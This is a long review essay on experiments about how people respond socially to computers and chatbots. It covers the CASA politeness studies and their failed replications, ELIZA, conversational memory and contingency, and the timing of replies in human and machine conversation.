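Adults who describe a green lump in mental terms may only be playing along with the experimenter. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University found a way to test for social responses without asking anyone to talk about a machine as if it had a mind. They took a rule that people follow with each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the other person still followed it.

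The best-known of these experiments is based on the rule that people soften their opinion of someone's work when that person is the one asking. Reeves and Nass illustrate this with a telephone call. If one of them rang a reader to ask what she thought of their book, she would probably say it was fine. If a stranger asked, she might be less kind. If people do the same with computers, they should rate a computer more highly when it asks about its own performance than when a second computer asks about it.

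### A computer that asked about itself

Nass and two co-authors published the experiment in 1994, with 30 Stanford undergraduates. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it from the original scripts and describes the procedure, which had four stages:

1. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as "Forty-three percent of American teenagers kiss on the first date", and the student rated how much she already knew about each. She believed that the computer was using her ratings to choose from a stock of 1,000 facts, but every student saw the same 20 in the same order.
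2. She took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. One asked what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. The questions had no objectively correct answers, though the students thought they did.
3. The computer marked her answers one at a time and displayed praise for its own teaching, with lines such as "Therefore, this computer performed extremely well." Every student got 8 out of 12.
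4. She rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 scales, for adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten students did this on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

The computer's praise for itself made it obvious which answer would be polite. Students who rated the computer on that same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on a different one gave it 4.5. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 compared with 2.5. Nass and his co-authors took this as a sign of white lies, since honest answers tend to vary more.

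The result is surprising because the computer gave so few social cues. It had no voice or face. Its text used "this computer" instead of "I", addressed the student as "you" and not by name, and never suggested a self or emotions. It had none of the cues that Lombard and Xu call primary. Its only social cues were written language, the role of a tutor and an appearance of responsiveness. The responsiveness was mostly fake, because each new fact appeared after the student had rated the last one, but its content didn't depend on her. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports the same pattern with voice-based computers and another 30 people.

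The students may have been polite to whoever wrote the software rather than to the computer. Sundar and Nass later designed experiments to test this objection, but the politeness experiment already partly answers it. Both computers were identical and asked the same questions about the same tutor, so politeness to the programmers should have raised the ratings on both.

The size of the effect is more worrying. The reported statistics imply a Cohen's *d* of about 1.6, which would mean that a randomly chosen student from the same-computer group gave a higher rating than one from the other group 87% of the time. With ten people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if *d* is above about 0.9, so the experiment could detect only a very large effect.

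### Flattery, teams, voices and favours

Nass's group tested several other social rules in the same way, also with small samples. In Fogg and Nass (1997), *Silicon sycophants*, 41 people did a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The people it flattered felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than those who got neutral feedback, even though they knew the flattery had nothing to do with their work. Sincere praise had much the same effect. These results are all self-reports, and a compliment might improve people's mood, as a kind horoscope does, without leading them to treat its source as a social partner.

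The team experiment included a measure of behaviour. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank 12 items, including a compass and two quarts of vodka, by their usefulness for survival in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer and ranked the items again. The program calculated the computer's ranking from the student's initial one, so that the two always differed by the same amount. Some students belonged to a "blue team" with a "blue computer", while others were each a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, some students expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others expected to be judged on their own work.

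Students who expected to be evaluated together with the computer felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final ranking closer to the computer's. The team name and colour had no detectable effect, although later accounts tend to describe the experiment as showing that people favour a computer labelled as a teammate. The effect of the shared evaluation also has a less social explanation, because a student who shares a grade with a computer has good reason to pay attention to its suggestions.

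In Nass, Moon and Green (1997), 40 people used computers whose only hint of gender was a voice. The researchers tested for three gender stereotypes and found all three. For example, people thought the female-voiced computer knew more about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one knew more about computers. These are social judgements about a machine, but they don't show that anyone treated it as a partner.

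The clearest evidence of changed behaviour came from an experiment on returning favours. In Fogg and Nass (1997), *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, 76 people used a computer to search for information and got either very useful or mediocre results. They could then help a computer build a colour palette by comparing colours on the screen for as long as they liked. Half did this on the computer they had just used and half on an identical one.

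After a useful search, people made 11.0 comparisons for the same computer but 5.9 for a different one. They also worked for longer (104 seconds against 60) and got more comparisons right. Unlike a rating, this help took people some time. After a mediocre search, people worked less accurately for the same computer than for a different one, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation.

However, the published statistics are hard to believe. Fogg and Nass report a *t* statistic of 14.60 for the number of comparisons. With 19 people in each group, this implies a *d* of about 4.7 and a standard deviation of about one comparison, even though people could stop the task whenever they wanted. The 14.60 may be an *F* statistic, which is the square of *t* when there are two groups. In that case *d* would be about 1.2, which is still very large.

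*I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) could not reproduce the effect. The helpful computer appeared to search 647 database entries for 22 seconds, gave relevant advice about surviving in a desert and awarded the student 47 points out of 50. The unhelpful one appeared to search 89 entries for two seconds, offered facts about the history of flashlights and awarded 13 points. The computer then asked for help with ranking colours. The 54 students ranked an average of 10.9 sets, with a standard deviation of 11.5, and the computer's helpfulness made no significant difference. The standard deviation was this large even after the researchers removed seven people who did far more rankings than everyone else, so it is very unlikely that the 1997 participants differed by only about one comparison.

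This is weaker evidence against Fogg and Nass than it appears, because every student stayed at the same computer, while the original finding depended on comparing the computer that had helped with another one. A student who has just received 13 out of 50 may also work hard on the colours to make up for it.

### What "mindless" means

In psychology, a script is a remembered sequence of behaviour for a familiar situation, such as ordering a beer in a bar. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) point out in *Building a Stronger CASA* that the social rules Nass and Moon had in mind are scripts meant for other people. Nass and Moon rejected the explanations that people believed computers were human or knowingly acted as if they were. They also included a case that didn't involve manners, in which people thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. Nass and Moon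 saw politeness to a computer as one example of a more general habit of reacting to a category without thinking.

Researchers cannot observe mindlessness directly, but they can test its consequences. Reeves and Nass thought that deliberately treating an object as human takes effort, so people tend not to do it when they are tired or distracted. An automatic response should not take that effort. Suppose half the students in the politeness experiment had to remember an eight-digit number throughout. If their politeness is automatic, they should be at least as polite as the others. If the task makes them less polite, their politeness was probably deliberate.

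Gambino and colleagues cite evidence against the theory's prediction that previous experience of computers makes little difference, including a study of teams in which the effect varied with that experience.

Gambino and colleagues point out that the studies that contradict CASA did not establish whether their participants were responding mindlessly. Participants might have noticed that they were dealing with a machine and decided to treat it as one, so the lack of a social response does not necessarily count against the theory. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to the studies that support CASA. If researchers call people mindless whenever they are polite and mindful whenever they aren't, no result can count against the theory. They need a separate measure of how much thought participants gave to their responses, which the classic experiments did not include.

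### The same experiment thirty years later

Heyselaar's replication had 132 participants from Radboud University in the Netherlands, more than four times as many as the original. She used an ordinary desktop computer and kept the original facts, test and wording, but left out the group that answered on paper.

| | 1994 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating, same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
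| Variation between people, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Variation between people, different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The effect size was *d* = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.37 to 0.31. This interval rules out an effect near the original 1.6, but not a small one. If the true *d* were 0.2, an experiment of this size would have about a one in five chance of detecting it.

Heyselaar thinks the effect was real in 1994 and has since worn off. The original students used computers every day, but mainly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was new. In her view, people respond socially to technology only while it is emerging. She notes that researchers found social responses to a talking car navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

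I doubt this explanation, at least in its present form.

Heyselaar did not measure how novel each technology was, and the classification seems to follow the results. Few people had used a chatbot in 2003, and it is not obvious why robots would have been new in 2016 but familiar in 2021. Gambino and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of politeness to smartphones as support for CASA, although smartphones were among the most familiar machines by then. A simple liking for new gadgets cannot explain the 1994 result either, because both groups rated the same gadget.

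Another explanation, which Heyselaar raises herself, is that people now assume computers are connected. A participant who walks to the next room may suppose that the second computer shares its data with the first, and so be polite to both. The averages fit this fairly well, because the different-computer rating rose to 5.7, whereas the same-computer rating should have fallen towards 4.5 if people had simply stopped being polite. However, Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the tutor more than Stanford students did. The variation between people doesn't settle the question either, since both 2022 figures lie between the 2.0 taken to indicate politeness and the 2.5 taken to indicate honesty. An experimenter could easily test the idea by telling half the participants that neither computer has a network connection.

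The 1994 result may also have been a fluke, or a large overestimate of a small effect. The 1999 experiment with voices makes a fluke less likely, but it came from the same laboratory and was just as small.

Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, had already failed to find the effect with robots. Their 107 participants had a short conversation with a robot and then evaluated it through the same robot, a different robot or a tablet. Participants who used the same robot did not rate it higher. Using a robot instead of the tablet did not increase anthropomorphism or social presence either. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a *d* of about 0.67 or more. Leichtmann and Nitsch warn that small samples are a problem in their study and across the field. Still, most people in 2020 had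 rarely talked to a robot, so Heyselaar's theory would predict politeness in this experiment.

Replications of this work are scarce. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only one replication of the 1999 paper, by Leichtmann and Nitsch, and records it as a failure. Recent studies have mostly adapted the old designs to new technology. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), Jones and Zellou moved the gendered-voice experiment to an app with commercially available synthetic voices, and found that the tutor's accent affected people's responses but its gender did not. But Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025), describe evidence that an AI's gender can influence behaviour such as willingness to donate money. Gender stereotyping of machines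 therefore seems to depend on the task or on how people learn the machine's gender, and may be less automatic than the 1997 experiment suggested.

Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CASA renovations*, found that social cues in an app for renting electric scooters improved people's attitudes to the scooter. They suggest that the cues may have worked by increasing anthropomorphism, the explanation that Nass and Moon had ruled out. The result shows that social cues can still affect attitudes to a fairly ordinary machine, but a better opinion of a scooter is much weaker evidence of social treatment than politeness towards it would be.

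### Habits learned from machines

Gambino and colleagues give a different reason why the old results might not last. In the early 1990s, people had learned nearly all their conversational scripts from other people. They now deal with voice assistants, chatbots and other talking machines so often that they can learn separate scripts for them, and follow these just as mindlessly. On this account, someone who says "weather tomorrow" to her kitchen speaker is using a short command out of habit, rather than holding back a "please".

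The theory covers only machines that people can take for a source of communication, rather than a channel for someone else's messages, so it excludes a stapler with googly eyes. Gambino and colleagues also speculate that the habits could spread in the other direction, so that people start to treat each other like computers.

If novelty causes social responses, they should fade as people get used to a machine. Learned scripts could instead make the responses grow, shrink or take a form that people don't use with each other. Long-term studies have found change in both directions. Heyselaar cites one in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable each time. Gambino and colleagues cite one in which children's social responses to robots declined, and another, harder to explain by novelty alone, in which people came to trust a smartphone assistant and see it as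 a partner only over two months.

Insults are better evidence that people follow a separate script with machines. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, describe De Angeli and Brahnam's study of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky. Users insulted it and made sexual remarks far more often and more aggressively than people do with each other, but not in the way they swear at a broken tool. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that people treat such a chatbot as "not quite an object and yet not quite human". They also thought the users knew their words were harmless, which makes the abuse sound more like a deliberate game than a mindless habit. Lima and Morisseau add that nobody outside the companies knows how common such abuse is with Siri or Alexa, because the companies don't release the conversations.

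Records of ordinary chatbot use show many blunt messages and declining politeness. This also fits the theory, since people may have developed a curt style for chatbots, much as they did for search engines. But the same pattern would appear if people never felt any need to be polite to a chatbot, or if they are too busy to type "please".

The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any result. Leichtmann and Nitsch's participants probably had no script for robots, yet a defender of the theory could say they applied one learned from voice assistants. Testing the theory requires describing a script in advance, and Gambino and colleagues accept that identifying the scripts is still the first step. The memory task described above could then help. If people are curt with chatbots out of habit, they should stay curt while remembering an eight-digit number. If they are naturally polite but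 suppress it because they know a chatbot is a machine, the distraction should make them somewhat more polite.

### Telling people that their partner is an AI

In the CASA experiments, participants know that their partner is a machine. Experiments that vary only what participants are told about the partner show how much social behaviour people reserve for other humans.

In an experiment by Schechtman et al., participants had a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. Some believed they were talking to a program, and others believed they were talking to a person in the room next door. Those who thought they were talking to a person did much more to establish a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people deferred more to an interviewer presented as human, and tried harder to engage or appease it, than they did with one presented as a computer.

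These results count against the strong claim that people treat computers just like people, but not against the weaker claim that people apply some social rules to computers, because someone can thank a machine and still save most of her effort for humans. The results are harder to reconcile with the two meta-analyses in which belief in a human controller made no difference to behaviour. The kind of behaviour studied may help explain the conflict, since a conversation or an interview gives people more chances to reassure and flatter a partner than many laboratory tasks do.

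Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, showed 307 people a dating profile with ten answers to questions designed to create closeness. Some participants thought the potential partner was human and others thought it was an AI, but a language model had written all the answers. This belief made no significant difference to how much closeness and romantic interest participants reported. Their reactions depended more on how good and how humanlike they found the answers.

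If participants were split evenly, the experiment could reliably detect a *d* of about 0.3, so it is unlikely to have missed a large effect of the label. It does not show why there was no large effect. Participants only read a profile, and nobody answered them or expected anything from them, so they had little occasion for the behaviour that Schechtman et al. observed. Readers in 2026 may also suspect that any polished dating profile is AI-written, whatever its label. The link between closeness and humanlike answers could also run the other way, with people who felt close to the partner then judging its answers to be more human.

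The label could also have two effects that cancel out. Gambino and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed the same conversational script with a robot or a human, and felt connected to the robot but found the human impersonal. People seem to expect more warmth from a human, so a person can disappoint them with words that would impress them coming from a machine. A "human" label on a dating profile might make readers more interested in the partner but also harder to please. Researchers could separate these effects by asking participants what they expect before they read the answers, or by revealing the label only afterwards.

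## Replies that fit what was said, and when they arrive

Unlike an AI-written dating profile, a chatbot always answers. By the two measures that John Watson proposed for infants, an ordinary chatbot is perfectly contingent, because it replies to every message and writes only when someone has written to it. A ticket machine is also perfectly contingent, but few people confide in one. The content and timing of a reply should therefore matter more than the fact that it comes.

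In 1988 the communication researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli distinguished three levels of exchange. In two-way communication, messages go in both directions but need not be related. In reactive communication, a reply responds to the message just before it. In fully interactive communication, a reply responds to a sequence of earlier messages. Researchers now use "message interactivity" for the degree to which each message builds on those before it.

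Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister, who is vegetarian, is coming to dinner on Friday. The chatbot suggests a mushroom lasagne, and she likes the idea. An hour later she writes that her oven has just broken. The next message she gets could be any of these:

| Level | The chatbot's reply | What the reply depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-way | "Did you know we have over 500 recipes?" | Nothing she has written |
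| Reactive | "Sorry about your oven. You could make a beef stew on the hob." | The broken oven |
| Fully interactive | "Then the lasagne is out. A chickpea curry only needs the hob, and your sister can eat it." | The oven, the earlier plan and the sister's diet |

The reactive reply is prompt, sympathetic and relevant to the oven, but it would still make her feel that nobody had been listening. Rafaeli later argued in *Networked interactivity* (1997) that interactive exchanges carry "a social, binding force". That paper was about people writing to each other through computers, so it doesn't show whether the same force works when one side is a program. The first good evidence on that question came from a program that barely managed the second level.

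### How ELIZA seemed to listen

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. People typed to it on a remote typewriter, and it typed back. The program searched each message for keywords and rearranged the words around them (Weizenbaum, 1966). Given "It seems that you hate me", it looked for the pattern "you … me", kept the word in between, swapped the pronouns and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb the same way, because it had no information about what "hate" means.

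ELIZA ranked some keywords above others. For "I know everybody laughed at me", a rule for "I" would have produced a dull reply such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher so that ELIZA could ask who in particular the person was thinking of. He had noticed that people who say "everybody" or "always" usually mean someone or something specific. ELIZA therefore contained a little knowledge about people, which Weizenbaum had supplied and the program had not learned from the conversation. Each pattern also had several replies, which ELIZA used in rotation so that it took longer to repeat itself.

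If a message contained no keyword, ELIZA could fall back on "Please go on" or "I see". It could also return to something the user had said earlier, because it stored a reworked copy of a sentence whenever "my" was the most important keyword in the message. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions that her boyfriend made her come here. Twelve messages later, after talking about her father, she types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. This counts as a fully interactive reply, and a rather perceptive one, although ELIZA produced it because "bullies" wasn't in its dictionary.

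Weizenbaum thought people felt understood by ELIZA in large part because of the setting. His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, and he found that ELIZA performed best when people were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the request, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. In the same way, people who typed to ELIZA credited it with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves, and so kept their sense of being heard and understood.

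Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, so they held a belief about the machine as well as responding to it socially. Others wanted privacy so they could confide in it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*.

Weizenbaum's account of ELIZA doesn't prove that apparent listening is enough, because he gave no figures and had no comparison group. Nobody knows whether the pronoun reversal mattered. A program that typed "I see" after every message might have done nearly as well with people who badly wanted to talk. He proposed testing this by making ELIZA worse in controlled steps and seeing at what point people stopped finding it credible.

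Weizenbaum acknowledged that ELIZA stored only a few sentences, discarded everything else, and was built to hide its failures to understand. He wrote that a real test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. Weizenbaum (1967) softened this somewhat in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, arguing that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely.

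### What a language model adds

A language model receives the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, each time it writes a new one. It generates the reply piece by piece, and each piece can depend on any part of that text. If the woman asks "Would she eat fish?", the model can connect "she" to the sister, even though the last message doesn't mention a sister. ELIZA could at best have repeated one of the woman's earlier sentences.

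The model can also combine things she said at different times. Weizenbaum hoped a future ELIZA would do this. If a man said he wasn't married and later mentioned his wife, the program would infer that he might be widowed, divorced or confused. Present-day chatbots routinely combine statements this way, but their replies vary in how much they show it. "A curry would work" may depend on everything the woman has written, yet it gives her no sign that the chatbot took account of her sister. A cue has to be noticeable, so a chatbot that mentions the sister probably seems more attentive than one that silently allows for her.

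By default, the model starts each new conversation with the woman without any record of the last. Developers get around this by saving notes or old messages and inserting the relevant ones into the text that the model receives. On Saturday the chatbot can then ask how the dinner went. The model itself hasn't changed since Friday, but its reply now depends on something she did the day before. Contingency in the experiments with infants operated over a second or so, while this kind of memory extends it over days or months. It also makes a new kind of failure possible, because the chatbot can visibly forget, for example by asking on Saturday whether she has any siblings when her sister came up on Friday.

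Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Human Bonds*, interviewed 12 users of Replika, an AI companion app. The users acknowledged its memory lapses, but these did not significantly hold back the relationship. They described Replika as supportive and non-judgemental, and didn't expect it to give back as much as they gave. Telling it about themselves mattered more to how close they became.

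People may excuse forgetfulness in a machine as they would in an elderly relative, or they may value having someone to talk to more than being remembered. However, the interviewees all had a relationship with Replika, so the sample probably missed anyone who deleted the app after it forgot their mother's death. The interviews show that some people become attached to a companion despite its poor memory, but they can't show how many people it puts off, or whether the same 12 would have felt closer to a companion with a better memory.

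### Showing people that the machine has kept track

Sundar, Bellur and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Importance of Contingency in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested the effect of a visible record. They built five versions of a film-search site called MovieHub and asked 110 American undergraduates to use the site to pick two classic films for a film night. One version showed no history, another showed the last two films the student had browsed or searched for, and a third showed the full history. The last two versions also showed the full history, and added a live chat with an assistant called Alex. Written instructions introduced Alex either as "a movie assistant", which students took to mean a person, or as a robot. In both cases the same person typed Alex's replies without knowing which instructions the student had seen.

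Afterwards the students filled in questionnaires with nine-point scales. Perceived contingency was how much the site's responses seemed to depend on what the student had done. Perceived interactivity was a more general impression, with items such as whether the site "enabled two-way communication".

| Version of the site | Perceived contingency | Perceived interactivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No history | 4.92 | 3.49 |
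| Last two films | 4.52 | 3.63 |
| Full history | 6.23 | 4.95 |
| Full history, chat with "robot" | 6.19 | 6.82 |
| Full history, chat with "human" | 6.36 | 6.72 |

So a list of old searches made the site seem about as contingent as a conversation with a live person did. The chat made the site seem much more interactive but barely more contingent. Whether students thought Alex was human also made little difference.

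I would be cautious about concluding that chat adds nothing, because the questionnaire was better suited to measuring the effect of the history list. Several items were about whether *the website* took account of the student's browsing and searching, which nearly describes the list itself. A student could have found Alex very attentive and still given the website the same score. Alex also followed a script with fixed greetings and questions, so the chat was less contingent than an ordinary conversation. Because every student who had the chat also had the full history, the experiment can't show what chat would do alone.

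A site that remembered two films scored below a site that remembered none (4.52 against 4.92), but the difference was not significant. Full history clearly scored higher than partial history, but its advantage over no history was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Sundar and colleagues suggest that people react badly when they are led to expect a memory from a machine and it falls short. The students were told to look at six films or more, so a list of two must have looked incomplete. If they are right, this is a useful warning for anyone designing a chatbot with a patchy memory, though it fits poorly with the tolerance of the Replika users.

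Students who perceived more contingency also reported being more absorbed in the site and liking it more. But they gave all these ratings in one sitting, so a student who enjoyed MovieHub may have given it high ratings on every scale. The researchers also recorded the behaviour of about half the students and found no significant difference between versions in time spent on the site or number of searches.

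More contingency isn't always better, either. In *Reactivity vs. interactivity*, Sundar, Brown and Kalyanaraman (1999) showed each of 60 people one of three versions of a political candidate's website. The more contingent the site was, the more interactive people found it. But they thought the candidate most caring and appealing, and agreed most with his policies, after using the moderately contingent version. In a similar experiment that Sundar and colleagues published in 2003, the most contingent version put the information behind two extra layers of links. People may simply dislike the extra clicking, so it would be a mistake to link the 1999 result to the ten-month-olds who preferred partly predictable replies.

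Language models allow a much cleaner test. An experimenter could give one group a chatbot that receives the whole conversation and another group the same chatbot receiving only the latest message. The delays, style and model would be identical, but the second chatbot would lack Rafaeli's third level. Counting how often people thank the chatbot or tell it something personal would be more informative than another questionnaire.

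### A fifth of a second

People in conversation avoid talking over each other and leave little silence between turns. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers and colleagues found this pattern in all ten languages they studied, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports the gaps they measured before answers to yes-or-no questions. The average was 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second. Japanese speakers were fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469.

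The average gap between speakers varies, though researchers in this field treat 200 milliseconds almost as a constant. English speakers averaged 236 milliseconds in that study, but between 410 and 480 in others reviewed in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, partly because researchers measure gaps differently. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of only 59 milliseconds. In Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, the gap between question and answer averaged 750 milliseconds, and about half of all silences lasted more than 900, according to *Expanded transition spaces*. A designer who wants a machine to pause like a person therefore has to choose which group of speakers it should match.

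Still, all these gaps are short compared with the time it takes to prepare an answer. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* notes that finding a single word and preparing to say it takes 600 milliseconds or more, and a whole sentence takes well over a second. Someone who answers after 200 milliseconds must have guessed how the other person's sentence would end and started preparing a reply before it did. A quick answer that fits is therefore decent evidence that the person was listening.

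People seem to treat a fast reply as a sign of connection. Dartmouth's *When two people are on the same page in a conversation* describes a study in which Emma Templeton and colleagues had 66 strangers hold ten conversations each, every one with a different partner. The faster people responded to each other, the more connected they felt. People who get on well might simply respond faster, so the researchers also edited recordings to shorten or lengthen the gaps and played them to other people. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* reports that these listeners thought the speakers were more connected when the gaps were shorter, although the words were the same. Gap length alone therefore affected how connected the speakers seemed, at least to listeners.

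In ordinary conversation, the gaps between turns usually change along with other behaviors. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* found that people who gave more verbal signs of validation also responded faster, and that people who asked more follow-up questions had partners who responded faster. The associations were weak, but they suggest why speed might work as a cue. If good listeners tend to respond quickly, people can learn to take a fast reply as a sign of good listening.

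A long gap is harder to interpret. Templeton later found that long gaps are awkward for strangers but not for friends. The answer matters too. Stivers and colleagues found that people confirm faster than they disconfirm, so a pause after "Are you free on Saturday?" is often the first sign of a no.

### Waiting for a chatbot

People don't expect a typed reply within 200 milliseconds. No one could read a long message and answer it that quickly, so an instant reply from a chatbot might be a sign that no person is there. But a person who takes a minute to answer "How are you?" seems distracted. Designers have tried to find a delay between these extremes, with mixed results.

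In *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, Wang and Lo (2025) tested an unusually wide range of response times. For five days, 160 people in Taiwan chatted with an AI companion that either answered almost at once or waited a random 10 to 60 seconds. (They give the faster time as 0.1 seconds in their description of the method but about three seconds in their summary.) The delay had no detectable effect on social presence, which averaged 4.30 for instant replies and 4.19 for delayed ones on a scale from 1 to 7. With groups of around 80, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as *d* = 0.5.

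The delay did seem to make young adults less satisfied with the service, but it had no clear effect on older adults. People aged 18 to 23 rated their satisfaction at 4.11 with instant replies and 3.29 with delayed ones, while people aged 56 to 81 gave ratings of 3.89 and 4.20. Wang and Lo conclude that older adults prefer a slower chatbot, but the older group's ratings varied so much that a difference of 0.31 is about what one would expect by chance. The older group was also no keener to go on using the slow version than the fast one. Every message drew replies from four characters with different personalities, one of them negative by design, so the experience was not much like talking to a companion.

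A moderate wait can help when people use a machine for tasks instead of companionship. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that people thought a language model's output was less thoughtful and less useful when it came after a short delay. A moderate delay improved their opinion, while a long one sometimes made them doubt the system's reliability. Some interpreted the wait as deliberation, and a few were patient or sympathetic towards the system. The delay affected how people judged the model's work, but not how they interacted with it.

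People seem to give virtual characters no credit for slow replies in free-flowing conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people tried agents with three levels of delay. Nobody told them that the agents differed in speed, but most said they would use the fastest and rejected the slowest. Delay also reduced their trust and made them less willing to carry on talking. The difference probably arises because someone who has asked for a business plan is judging a product and counts effort in its favour, while someone who is chatting is used to partners who start answering before the question has quite finished.

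Typing indicators, such as the three moving dots in many messaging apps, are meant to make a wait easier to interpret. In experiments from 2018, Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues found that such an indicator made a chatbot seem more socially present, but only to people who had not used chatbots before. In a later experiment with 202 people, they found that delays also worked better on newcomers than on experienced users. If the indicator works only on newcomers, it has been losing its effect, because far fewer people are new to chatbots now. People who have learned that a program doesn't type have no reason to be impressed by the dots. This is roughly what Gambino and colleagues' theory of scripts learned from machines would predict.

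People seem to take a delay as a sign of thought or of failure depending on what they can suppose the machine is doing. Sundar and colleagues mention a study by Buell and Norton in which a travel site displayed a changing list of the sites and fares it was searching. People thought the site was working harder for them and valued it more. A blank screen for the same length of time gives them no explanation for the wait except a bad connection. Difficulty also matters, since a ten-second wait seems reasonable for a tax question but absurd for a greeting.

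People often guess wrong about why a reply is delayed. ELIZA's response time depended partly on how many other people were using the same computer, and a chatbot today may be slow because its servers are busy. Some delays do reflect the difficulty of the question, since many current models generate long intermediate reasoning before they answer a hard one. But a developer can also add a pause just to look like thought, and the user has no way to tell the difference.

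### Machines that listen while they talk

Speech makes the timing problem harder. A conventional voice assistant waits until the user seems to have finished, turns the speech into text, has a language model produce an answer, and then turns the answer into speech. If it waits for half a second of silence to be sure the user has stopped, the pause is already more than twice as long as a typical gap between human speakers before it starts on the answer. If it waits for less, it will interrupt people who have only paused for breath.

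People avoid this problem because they don't wait for silence. Some newer systems, called full-duplex, also process incoming speech continuously, even while speaking. They can stop when a user interrupts, or say "mm-hm" while the user keeps talking. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, had a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice. OpenAI reported the same year that its GPT-4o model could respond to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, and in as little as 232. Both systems' delays are within the range of average response times across human languages.

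People vary their timing, though. They answer "yes" faster than "no", and they leave longer gaps with friends without awkwardness. A machine that answered everything after exactly 200 milliseconds would match the human average but seem glib when asked "Do you think I should leave my husband?" A fast reply is also weaker evidence of listening when it comes from a machine, because a person has to follow what the other is saying to answer quickly, while a program can immediately produce "That's a great question" without having processed the question.

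### Whether adults can detect contingency alone

Infants followed the gaze of a faceless object because it had responded to them. The same test is hard to run on adults with a chatbot, because a chatbot also uses language and adults already know what it is. Researchers have therefore built situations in which responsiveness is almost the only cue.

The simplest of these is the perceptual crossing experiment, which Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart published in 2009. Two blindfolded people in separate rooms each moved a cursor left and right along the same invisible line. A participant felt a tap on the finger whenever her cursor crossed her partner's cursor, a fixed object, or a lure that copied the partner's every movement at a set distance from the partner's cursor. She had to click whenever she thought she had met the other person.

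The lure was a yoked control. It moved exactly as a live person was moving at that moment, but it couldn't respond, because the partner felt nothing when the participant touched the lure. Only the partner's cursor both moved like a person and could respond to the participant.

About 66% of clicks were on the partner, 23% on the lure and 11% on the fixed object. Participants couldn't tell the partner from the lure, though, since for each contact they were at least as likely to click on the lure. They clicked on the partner more because they touched the partner's cursor far more often. When two people's cursors met, both felt a tap and both turned back to investigate, so they met again, whereas someone who turned back towards a lure usually found that it had moved on.

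So the adults' behaviour depended on whether the other party responded, although their individual judgements did not. This fits the distinction between what people do and what they believe. Someone might settle into a rhythm with a responsive machine without concluding that anybody is there. The result is also a reason for caution about yoked controls, because a responsive partner changes what the participant does next, and so changes which events occur as well as their order.

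In 2011, Ulrich Pfeiffer and colleagues published what they called a non-verbal Turing test. Adults looked at a face on a screen while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The face could follow their gaze to an object or look elsewhere, and they had to decide whether a person or a computer was controlling it, though it was always a computer. Their decision depended partly on how often the face followed their gaze and partly on what they believed their partner was trying to do. A competing partner, for example, has good reason not to follow someone's gaze.

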